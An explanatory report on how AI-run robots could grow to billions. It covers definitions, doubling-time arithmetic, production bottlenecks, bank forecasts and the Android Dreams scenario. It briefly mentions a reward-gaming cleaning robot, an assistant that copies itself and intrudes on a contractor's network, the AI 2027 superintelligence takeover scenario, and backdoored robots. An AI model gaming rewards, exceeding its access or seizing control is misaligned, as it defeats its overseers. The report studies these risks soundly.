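# Pathways to a World of Billions or Trillions of Robots Run by AI

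## What counts as a robot agent, and how populations of machines grow

Researchers and forecasters have written several step-by-step accounts of how today's artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to billions or trillions of machines acting in the physical world without human direction. The accounts disagree about the mechanism, and their dates differ by decades. Some begin with factories that switch to making robots, or with firms and households that buy machines as prices fall. In others, robots build the factories that make more robots, an AI seizes control of production, or people gradually lose their influence through trade and military competition. In one, governments slow the process by treaty.

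Comparing these accounts requires a few defined terms and some arithmetic. Writers use "robot", "agent" and "AI" loosely, so "a billion agents" can describe very different worlds.

### Robots and agents

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as any engineered physical entity that can sense itself or its surroundings and physically affect the world. This includes self-driving cars, drones, humanoids, factory arms and remotely operated surgical instruments. A robot in this sense doesn't need to contain AI. Early robotic vacuum cleaners qualify, as do the surgical instruments, even though a surgeon makes all the decisions.

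An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Older definitions were broader. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, has stricter criteria. A system must do most tasks independently, though it can still rely on its user for critical decisions. It must also break a high-level objective such as "make money" into subgoals and use software tools to change its environment, not just converse.

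An embodied agent is an AI agent that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a humanoid, arm, vehicle or drone. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place these systems where robotics and agentic AI overlap. That excludes a typical industrial arm, which has little autonomy, and a virtual assistant, which has no body even if it acts autonomously. They concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for the latest stage of ordinary robotics.

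The number of robots differs from the number of embodied agents. Amazon has deployed a million robots in its warehouses. Of the models it describes, which include shelf-lifters and parcel-carriers, it calls only Proteus fully autonomous.

### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Cost matters because an AI that did an accountant's work for ten times the salary would not replace the accountant. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give to people.

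Critics have attacked this definition and competing ones. One objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) is that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Another is that a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, covers cognitive tasks and so seems to exclude physical ones such as locomotion. The distinction matters for robots because AGI could run in data centres for years before anyone builds a machine with the hands for plumbing, and cheap robots could fill warehouses without AGI.

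Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A system that outperforms all living mathematicians but negotiates like a novice is not superintelligent.

An AI is misaligned when it has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they add that the humans in question may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Their glossary also describes two ways in which training can go wrong:

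- **Goal misspecification:** the stated objective is a poor stand-in for the real one. A cleaning robot that earns reward for floors with no visible dirt may push the dirt under a rug.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the system learns a goal that fits its training and then applies it wrongly elsewhere. A delivery robot that trained only in buildings with the exit at the end of the corridor may head for the end of every corridor.

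Neither of these robots has a broken part. Unlike a machine with a burnt-out motor, which usually stops, a misaligned machine keeps working competently toward the wrong goal.

### Bodies, copies and decision-makers

There are at least three ways to count a robot population: by bodies, by running copies of the AI software, or by distinct decision-makers, meaning systems or groups of systems that each pursue one coherent set of goals.

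Amazon's warehouses show that the number of robots can differ greatly from the number of AI models directing them. The company has a million robots in more than 300 facilities and has introduced an AI model, DeepFleet, to coordinate their movement. It compares the model to a traffic management system and expects it to cut travel time by 10 percent. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's researchers, describes a family of models under that name, trained on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots. A model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and a company can run one copy of it or thousands.

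Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, controlled up to 96 robots from six cloud servers, which had 48 graphics chips in total and also handled the training. The robots pooled their experience into one shared policy, the software that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and received improved versions of it. Different robots could be running different versions at the same time. An observer could fairly count 96 robots, one constantly revised policy, or the number of versions in use at that moment.

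*CHORUS* (Doshi, Gao and colleagues at Stanford University, 2026) tested teams of two or three robots with no central controller. Each robot ran its own copy of one model, saw only through its own cameras and exchanged no messages with the others. The copies can run outside the robots, since several machines can send queries to one shared computer. In one test, a scripted arm moved a book sideways during a handover. The receiving robot recovered in 17 of 20 trials when its model had learned from both robots' viewpoints, compared with 9 of 20 when it had learned only from its own. Twenty trials of one task is thin evidence, but it suggests that copies of a model could work together without a central controller or communicating with each other, because each has learned what its partner is likely to do.

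Decision-makers are the hardest to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which call on models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

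Arbel and colleagues would count AI agents by their goals. In their example, the law should treat identical twins as two agents if each cares only about herself, because punishing one would not deter the other. It should treat them as one agent if each is content so long as either succeeds, because one will take the blame while the other carries on. But nobody can observe an AI's goals directly, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

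Suppose, then, that a newspaper reports "a billion AI agents". The phrase would fit any of these worlds:

| Arrangement | Bodies | Running copies | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central system directs every household robot | 1 billion | One, or many under a single planner | 1 |
| Each robot runs its own copy and serves its own household | 1 billion | 1 billion | Up to 1 billion |
| Each robot runs its own copy, but training has given all copies the same overriding goal | 1 billion | 1 billion | In effect, 1 |
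| A billion software assistants run in data centres | None | Far fewer than 1 billion, if assistants share copies | Anywhere from 1 to 1 billion |

To an observer, the second and third worlds look the same unless a household wants something that conflicts with the goal the copies share.

Large published numbers often describe the fourth. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts the friends, as their users would, not the hardware. He also expects robots to make up only a small portion of the total.

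### Doubling times

Most accounts of a robot build-up describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. The number of doublings between two population sizes is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A billion is a thousand times a million, and ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so going from one million machines to one billion takes about 10 doublings. Going on to one trillion takes about 10 more. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the years:

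| Doubling time | Growth per year | 1 million to 1 billion | 1 million to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3 years | 26% | 30 years | 60 years |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 200 years | 400 years |

The time needed to reach a billion robots depends much less on the starting number than on the doubling time. Starting with four million machines instead of one million saves only two doublings, while doubling every three years instead of every year adds two decades.

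Most of the machines are also built in the last few years. If a population doubles every year and reaches a billion in year ten, it is about 32 million in year five, or 3 percent of the final figure. An observer in year five could reasonably conclude that little was happening. Production also has to grow, from one million robots added in the first year to about 500 million in the tenth.

If factory output is fixed, the total number of robots built grows linearly instead. At ten million robots a year, building a billion would take a century. If each robot wore out after ten years, the working population would never exceed 100 million.

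The table assumes a constant doubling time, which few industries sustain for long. Growth could slow as energy, materials or buyers run short, or speed up once robots can build more robots and factories, a process some writers call an industrial explosion.

### Learning curves

Growth in robot production may lead to further growth, partly by lowering costs. Under Wright's law, also called the learning curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in the 1930s.

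Average selling prices for humanoid robots ranged up to $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. If the 10,000th robot sells for that much, price falls in proportion to cost, and each doubling of the total built cuts cost by 20 percent (a 20 percent learning rate), the 20,000th robot would sell for $160,000 and the 40,000th for $128,000. After ten doublings, at roughly ten million robots, the price would be about $21,500. With a 10 percent learning rate it would still be about $70,000, so a modest change in the assumed rate can make the difference between the price of a cheap car and that of an expensive one.

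The learning curve relates cost to cumulative output rather than time. A manufacturer that has built 10,000 robots and keeps making 10,000 a year doubles its total in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Costs keep falling quickly only if annual output keeps growing, which requires each price cut to bring in enough new buyers. Causation can also run the other way, since a product that becomes cheaper for unrelated reasons will sell more. A past learning curve is therefore weak evidence that building more robots would, by itself, make them cheap.

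### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

Writers use these quantities in three ways, sometimes within one document. One is to build a scenario, which is a dated, causally connected account of one possible future. The story of the assistant and its seventeen copies is a short example. Arbel and colleagues' argument does not depend on those exact events happening in 2030, and a critic would ask whether each step could plausibly lead to the next.

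A forecast attaches a probability or a range to an outcome, so people can later check it against what happened, which they can't do in the same way with a scenario. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds" (AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence) by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. His 95 percent interval spans several orders of magnitude.

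A recommendation is a claim about what people ought to do. For example, Arbel and colleagues want the law to create "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Such advice can be sound even if no legislature is likely to take it. A recommendation is easy to mistake for a forecast when it is written as a scenario. A year-by-year story in which governments sign a treaty may describe what its writers hope for, even though they expect no treaty.

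## From thousands of robots to millions: what factories could make by 2030

Factories have yet to build their first million humanoid robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how soon factories could be building millions a year. They assume, without arguing that it will happen, that robots become able to do most manual tasks within a few years, so that demand is nearly unlimited.

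### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière cover five types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Robot arms are the oldest of these markets. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the total number of installed industrial robots at more than 5 million in 2025 and perhaps 5.5 million in 2026. Annual sales have been flat at about 500,000 since 2021, but Deloitte thinks they could reach a million by 2030.

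The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85 percent of the humanoids deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. That demand is weak evidence of how many robots a warehouse would buy. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight, because humanoid makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines and could grow quickly once they do.

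They trust the quadruped trend more. Companies buy four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers sell them for over 90 percent less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics does. An entry-level model costs about $1,600.

If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031. These figures fit running totals much better than annual output, although they look annual. If drone output starts at 16 million a year in 2025 and doubles every 33 months, it reaches about 73 million a year in 2031 and totals about 270 million over the whole period. The same calculation for quadrupeds gives 12 million a year and 21 million in total. The distinction hardly matters for humanoids, because their output quadruples every year and the last year therefore accounts for three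 quarters of the total.

### Output in 2026

A six-month doubling time would take humanoids from 16,000 in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026, though the actual figure will probably be somewhat lower. The 2025 figure matches the count of installations in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint has since counted shipments of more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments equaled the third quarter's, the 2026 total would be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure.

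Other counts differ a good deal. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger number from China's industry ministry, where an official said production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and would pass 100,000 for the year. The wording leaves open whether the 40,000 includes earlier years, although Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* treats it as output for the half-year alone.

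Part of the gap may be robots that factories have built but not yet shipped, and part probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. In August, Unitree said it had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids to date, a count that excludes models on wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). AgiBot passed 20,000 robots in September. City News Service calls them "general-purpose embodied robots", while Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) calls them humanoids. PrimeBOT, which makes cheap consumer machines, went from its 5,000th "personal robot" to its 10,000th in two weeks, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace it would make 130,000 a year, so whether its product counts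 as a humanoid could change the world total severalfold.

Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) wrongly describes all 400,000 robots that Toyota plans to add to its plants as humanoids. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) explains that most would be conventional industrial machines, many of them replacing old equipment. The additions would begin in 2028 and have no approved budget.

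All the counts show output rising steeply, and faster than forecasters expected. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 14,000 humanoids to 28,000 and then to 50,000 within six months, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Among the new production lines, one run by Leju Robotics and a partner makes a robot every 30 minutes and one in Shenzhen makes one every 15, according to Heute's *China baut Roboter im 15-Minuten-Takt*. The Shenzhen line could make 35,000 a year if it ran day and night. Chinese regulators have warned that the market is overheating.

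The mix of buyers has slowly begun to change. Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, data production and research. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 machines. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

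### What happened when demand jumped before

To estimate how far a sudden leap in usefulness could speed things up, Denain and Rivière looked for complex products that the world abruptly needed in large numbers. They compared how much annual output multiplied each year before and after the shock:

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
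| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Rubber and drones fall outside that range, in opposite directions. Rubber output had been flat, and the industry took four years to build even with huge government investment. Drone makers began in small workshops without conventional factories and went on to produce more than 2 million drones a year.

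The projection for humanoids first assumes that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, which would put output at about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Output in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 64,000 a year. Reaching 200,000 from there would take a doubling roughly every ten months, so this part of the projection looks realistic.

They then suppose that the shock arrives. A nine-month doubling time means output grows 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold annual growth, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold. After three years, output rises from 200,000 a year to 9 million or 34 million, which they round to a range of 10 to 30 million. They use the same method to project that quadruped output would rise from 500,000 a year to between 15 and 60 million.

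The upper ends are doubtful. Growth of 5.5-fold a year is faster than any case in the table, including rubber, because the method takes the speed-up from industries that were growing slowly and applies it to one already growing fast. Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to their makers than tanks were, but robot companies can't order car plants to switch production, as wartime governments could.

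### Factories

Historical growth rates don't show what would limit production, so Denain and Rivière also worked from the bottom up. One constraint is the time it takes to build a plant. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They consider six to nine months reasonable for China if money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

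The estimate of the space needed is based on RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory belonging to the American company Agility Robotics. The factory covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. At 60 percent of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot made at a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet. The estimate equates this to about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

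These figures are based on RoboFab's goals, but it now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The staffing estimate is also optimistic. RoboFab plans for 500 workers, and the same ratio across 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000, though Denain and Rivière expect economies of scale to reduce that number. Even 800,000 workers would be manageable for an industry of that size, so the delay in opening the first plants matters more than the labour.

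### The part that runs out first

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly abundant. The exception is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

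There are three main kinds, and dividing world output by the number in each robot gives a ceiling on humanoid production:

| Reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (load-bearing joints such as thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and fingers) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

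The supply of reducers therefore caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. This assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, but other machines need them too. Quadrupeds, for example, could reach their own cap of 750,000 a year only by using all the planetary reducers. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) would run short next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

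Robot makers' choices could raise or lower the cap. Denain and Rivière base their parts list on a fairly basic humanoid without dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If most makers did the same, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. On the supply side, Unitree makes its own reducers, according to Counterpoint Research. An estimate that counted only specialist suppliers' sales would miss these.

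Reducer production is still easier to expand than computer chip production, because machining reducers requires micrometre rather than nanometre precision and no clean room. Denain and Rivière treat a fourfold increase by 2030 as a reasonable floor, consistent with current expansion plans, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a sudden surge in demand. The larger increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

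Politics may limit robot production as much as machining capacity does. A world total is calculated as if any robot maker could buy any reducer. Global Times reports that Chinese exporters will need licences from 29 December 2026 for certain legged robots and for specified robot joints, software and technologies. If officials refuse many of those licences, factories outside China would be able to make fewer robots than the world total implies.

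### Output by the end of 2030

Putting the two approaches together, Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rates that factories could reach at the end of 2030 if the shock came at the end of 2027:

- **Humanoids:** 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands.
- **Quadrupeds:** 2 to 5 million is clearly achievable, with 8 to 15 million as the central estimate.
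- **Drones:** 100 to 200 million looks achievable and 300 to 500 million is ambitious. A billion would need far more propellers than the world makes now.

The humanoid range is lower than the range based on wartime precedents because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

Market researchers, who forecast sales without assuming robots will suddenly become much more capable, expect much lower sales. IDC predicts 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global predicts 500,000. Omdia, another research firm, doesn't expect shipments to reach a million a year until the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Today's supply of reducers could meet, or nearly meet, these forecasts. On Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), a public forecasting question, 23 forecasters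 put total sales of humanoids for household chores before 2031 at about 3.5 million.

Denain and Rivière don't estimate how likely the shock is, so their ranges aren't a forecast for 2030. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they mostly set aside two things that could push output higher: robots that help build robots, and a superintelligent AI that directs the expansion. Both omissions matter less before 2030 than after it, since robots can't contribute much to production until there are a lot of them. Daniel Kokotajlo gave feedback on the report and Romeo Dean contributed ideas. Both take the faster possibilities seriously and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence takes over a robot economy.

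### Forecasts of billions

Some published forecasts are hundreds of times larger. *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024), from the bank Citi, predicts 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and 4 billion by 2050. Its count covers AI robots that move, for uses that include cleaning, driving and delivery, so robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars qualify. The starting figure also suggests a broad count. Citi's *CIP The Rise of AI Robots Transcript* describes the forecast as fourfold growth by 2035 and twelvefold by 2050, which implies that about 330 million AI robots already exist. Industrial arms and humanoids together total under 6 million, and only household machines are numerous enough to account for most of the rest.

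Citi's forecast of growth from 330 million to 1.3 billion robots in eleven years means doubling every five and a half years, which is slower than wheeled robots are growing now. Citi expects far fewer humanoids, almost 650 million by 2050. In a later report, *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), the bank doubts that the human shape suits many jobs, and cites battery power and dexterity as problems.

Other firms define "robot" differently. ABI Research expects nearly 13 million robots in circulation by 2030, about a hundredth of the number Citi expects by 2035. ABI counts mobile, industrial, collaborative and humanoid robots, as well as exoskeletons. Barclays includes self-driving vehicles and drones in its forecast of a trillion-dollar market in 2035, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Vehicles Steer Robotics Growth*. Deloitte notes that some definitions of "robot" include dishwashers.

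Morgan Stanley's and Elon Musk's forecasts cover only humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley expects about a billion by 2050, in an industry worth $5 trillion. Musk has predicted 10 billion by 2040, more than one for every person alive.

Every robot at work on a given date must have left the factory within its own lifetime. If a robot lasts ten years, the average output over the decade before that date is a tenth of the stock:

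| Forecast | Stock | Average output over the preceding decade |
|---|---|---|
| Citi, all AI robots, 2035 | 1.3 billion | 130 million a year |
| Citi, all AI robots, 2050 | 4 billion | 400 million a year |
| Citi, humanoids, 2050 | 650 million | 65 million a year |
| Morgan Stanley, humanoids, 2050 | 1 billion | 100 million a year |
| Musk, humanoids, 2040 | 10 billion | 1 billion a year |

For comparison, factories made about 50 million robots of all five types in 2025, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners and drones.

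To reach Musk's number, annual output would have to double every ten months for fourteen years, from about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to more than 5 billion in 2040. That is more than 500 times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030. The two banks' forecasts for humanoids require much slower growth, since output could reach 100 million a year in 2045 by doubling about every 21 months from its present level.

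All three forecasters have something to gain from optimism. Musk runs Tesla, which makes Optimus and shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, by Omdia's count. Citi and Morgan Stanley sell research and financial services to investors and to companies that raise money, and a large future market is good for that business. These incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, and Morgan Stanley had to raise its 2026 forecast twice because it was too low. But publishing a forecast for 2050 carries little risk, since few clients will check it then.

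### After 2030

Even under Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures, production would have to keep growing well past 2030 to reach billions of robots, since a steady 10 million a year would take a century to produce a billion. To build a billion between 2031 and 2040, factories that made 10 million in 2030 would have to double their output about every two years, reaching roughly 300 million in 2040. If they made 3 million in 2030, their output would have to double every 17 months.

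Whether buyers want that many robots will depend largely on cost. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates how far the cost of a humanoid would fall from $100,000 if annual output grew a thousandfold from about 10,000. With a 20 percent learning rate, as for solar panels, it would fall to about $11,000. Todd notes that rates in other industries have ranged from 5 percent, which would leave the cost at $60,000, to 40 percent, which would cut it to $600.

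As a rough check, IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, as reported by City News Service, imply an average price of about $30,000 per humanoid. Shipments grew more than fivefold in a year and revenue a little over fourfold, so the average price fell by about a fifth. Much of that drop could reflect a shift towards small, simple models for shows and classrooms, in which case the price of a machine that can do a warehouse worker's job may have fallen more slowly.

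## A commercial path to 2045: the Android Dreams scenario

*Android Dreams* is a scenario centred on price, in which robots spread because companies can profit from renting out their labour. The author, who had worked on AI for robots at Tesla Optimus and the start-up Dyna Robotics, published it on 13 November 2025. It predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045. The author's announcement on X, quoted in *Research Notes*, also predicted "EGI by 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045", where EGI means embodied general intelligence. The scenario's first EGI model performs most tasks in a new place about as well as an average person.

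The companies are invented, and each represents a type. Waytek is an American start-up with simple robots for single tasks, Noumena is an American humanoid maker, Unioak is a Chinese one, and OpenBrain is a leading AI laboratory. Their eras overlap, so Waytek is still growing when Noumena overtakes it.

### The data shortage

Developers first pre-train a language model by having it predict text from the internet. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems billions of times and learns from its successes, which is called reinforcement learning.

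Robots lack the material for either stage. "Android Dreams" estimates that the largest collection of recorded robot actions is less than 0.01 percent of the size of a leading language model's training data. Practice is also slow. A robot that folds a shirt every minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to make a billion attempts.

The plot follows a series of cheaper ways around this shortage:

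| Source of data | What it records | Equipment per worker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation (a person steers the robot) | Camera images and the robot's exact movements | $40,000 | Slow and expensive to vary |
| Exoskeleton (a frame the worker wears) | The worker's joint movements | $5,000 | A human body moves differently from the robot |
| Cameras at work | Video of people doing their jobs | $150–300 | No direct record of force or joint angles |
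| Existing internet video | Almost everything people do | None | As above, and often filmed from a poor angle |

Teleoperation came first because its recordings are the easiest to learn from. Each camera image is paired with the movement the operator made next. Engineers use these pairs to train a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. Most such models start from a model already trained on ordinary pictures and text, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a towel is.

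### Narrow robots, 2026–2030

In 2026, Waytek buys cheap Chinese hardware and collects teleoperated data on one simple job, package sorting, until its robots reach 80 percent of human performance. It then charges customers for each hour of robot work. Customers don't have to buy or repair the robots.

Suppose the robot costs $10 an hour and a worker costs $20. At 80 percent of human speed, the robot does an hour's worth of human work for $12.50. It would break even at half the worker's speed, so a company can sell robots that are much slower than people. The saving depends on supervision, though, because people still have to help when robots get stuck. If one $20-an-hour supervisor can look after only four robots, the cost rises to $18.75 and most of the saving disappears. With twenty robots per supervisor, the cost is $13.75.

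Waytek soon switches to exoskeletons, which capture finer hand movements at an eighth of the price. Its working robots also supply data for reinforcement learning, which raises their speed to 90 and then 95 percent of a human's. By 2030 it has more than 100,000 robots folding hotel towels, handling food and sorting packages.

Android Dreams, in its heading for this period, gives Waytek $10 billion in annual revenue, which is too much for a fleet of 100,000 robots. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at $10 an hour earns $40,000, so the fleet would earn $4 billion. Even running nonstop, it would earn less than $9 billion. To reach $10 billion at 4,000 hours a year, Waytek would need either 250,000 robots or a price of $25 an hour, which is more than the worker costs.

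The company can't easily expand into new jobs, because each one takes months of data collection and adjustment to a customer's routines. Android Dreams estimates that reaching general ability this way would take more than ten years and tens of billions of dollars.

### Humanoids that learn from video, 2027–2032

Noumena's solution is to film people at work. Software estimates their body and hand movements from the video, and a large model learns to imitate them. Specialist data companies sign contracts with workplaces, install the cameras, sell the recordings and then help bring humanoids into the same buildings. Manufacturing and farming come first, and mining and construction later. The robots still can't start a job without video of that job.

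Imitation gets the robots to about 80 percent of human speed. To get faster, they practise in a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would probably happen after each movement. A robot can fail there thousands of times without breaking anything, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds. Noumena trains its world models on millions of hours of data from its working robots, and practice in them takes its humanoids past human speed. Mistakes in a world model can mislead the robot. If a cup in the generated video sticks to any hand that touches it, for example, the robot may never learn to grip.

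Noumena first replaces the workers in its own humanoid factories. Android Dreams doesn't predict an immediate explosion in production, because factory design, conventional machinery and raw materials still limit growth. The self-reinforcing loop begins another 10 to 15 years later.

By then China is far ahead on cost. "Android Dreams" assumes a 20 percent learning rate for parts, which lowers the price of a harmonic drive (a strain wave reducer) from $250 to $100. This matches four doublings of cumulative production, a 16-fold increase, which would bring the price to $102. A humanoid with a dozen of these drives would cost nearly $1,800 less.

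The American response is to automate and subsidise the production of actuators, which make up 30 to 50 percent of a robot's cost. Labour accounts for about 60 percent of the cost of an actuator, so Android Dreams considers actuators ideal for automation. But eliminating all that labour would cut the cost of the whole robot by only 18 to 30 percent, even if the machines replacing it were free. Earlier in the scenario, Chinese actuators cost roughly a twentieth as much as American ones. Without labour costs, the American part would still be about eight times as expensive as the Chinese one, and subsidies or tariffs would have to cover the difference.

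### General ability, 2031–2045

Two inventions end the need to film every job. In 2029, OpenBrain gives its software agents a long-term memory, so they can keep learning after release. Its researchers then find a way to extract robot movements from video-generating models. The reasoning is that a model that can generate a convincing video of hands tying a shoelace must already contain much of what a robot needs to tie one. Together, these inventions produce EGI-1, and humanoids move into construction, shops, hospitals, schools and eventually homes. Cheap single-purpose arms continue to sell because repetitive jobs such as folding towels don't require a humanoid.

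Factories are now the main limit, and Chinese companies make millions of humanoids a week. Even that may be too few for robots to outnumber people in 2045. With more than nine billion people and robots that last ten years each, output over the preceding decade would have to average about 17 million a week. The prediction isn't limited to humanoids, so simpler robots could make up some of the difference.

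The two headline predictions also imply very cheap labour. World output is somewhat over $110 trillion a year, and 1.4 billion robots would earn half of that at $40,000 each. Unless the economy had grown enormously, nine billion robots would earn the same total at only about $6,000 each, or $1.50 an hour. Both predictions can hold, but Waytek's business model of charging half a human wage would have disappeared long before.

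### Rivalry, lost jobs and obedient machines

In Android Dreams, China's government drives automation because its population is ageing, and it subsidises its robot makers. It also builds backdoors (hidden means of access) into exported robots. The US government realises too late that millions of Chinese machines in American workplaces are a security threat. The two countries fight proxy conflicts on other continents but avoid a direct war. China dominates manufacturing, and the United States dominates computing and AI software.

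China's new export licences already complicate the first stage of the scenario. Waytek depends on Chinese hardware, so China could use the licences to slow an American company in Waytek's position years before the US government worried about backdoors.

In the United States, manual workers who lose their jobs join office workers displaced by software in demanding a basic income. By the early 2030s, automation has displaced nearly 10 percent of the population. Some citizens call for taxes of up to 70 percent on the profits of companies that automate, and the companies reply that they need the money to compete with China. A basic income also makes human labour more expensive, which gives employers another reason to automate. Unemployment eventually approaches 90 percent in both the United States and China.

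In one scene, workers refuse to let cameras record them because they know they will lose their jobs soon afterwards. Android Dreams mentions the refusal only in passing, but it should matter more, because Noumena's method needs film of every job it automates. A union that kept cameras out of American workplaces could stop the method there, while companies in countries with weaker unions carried on.

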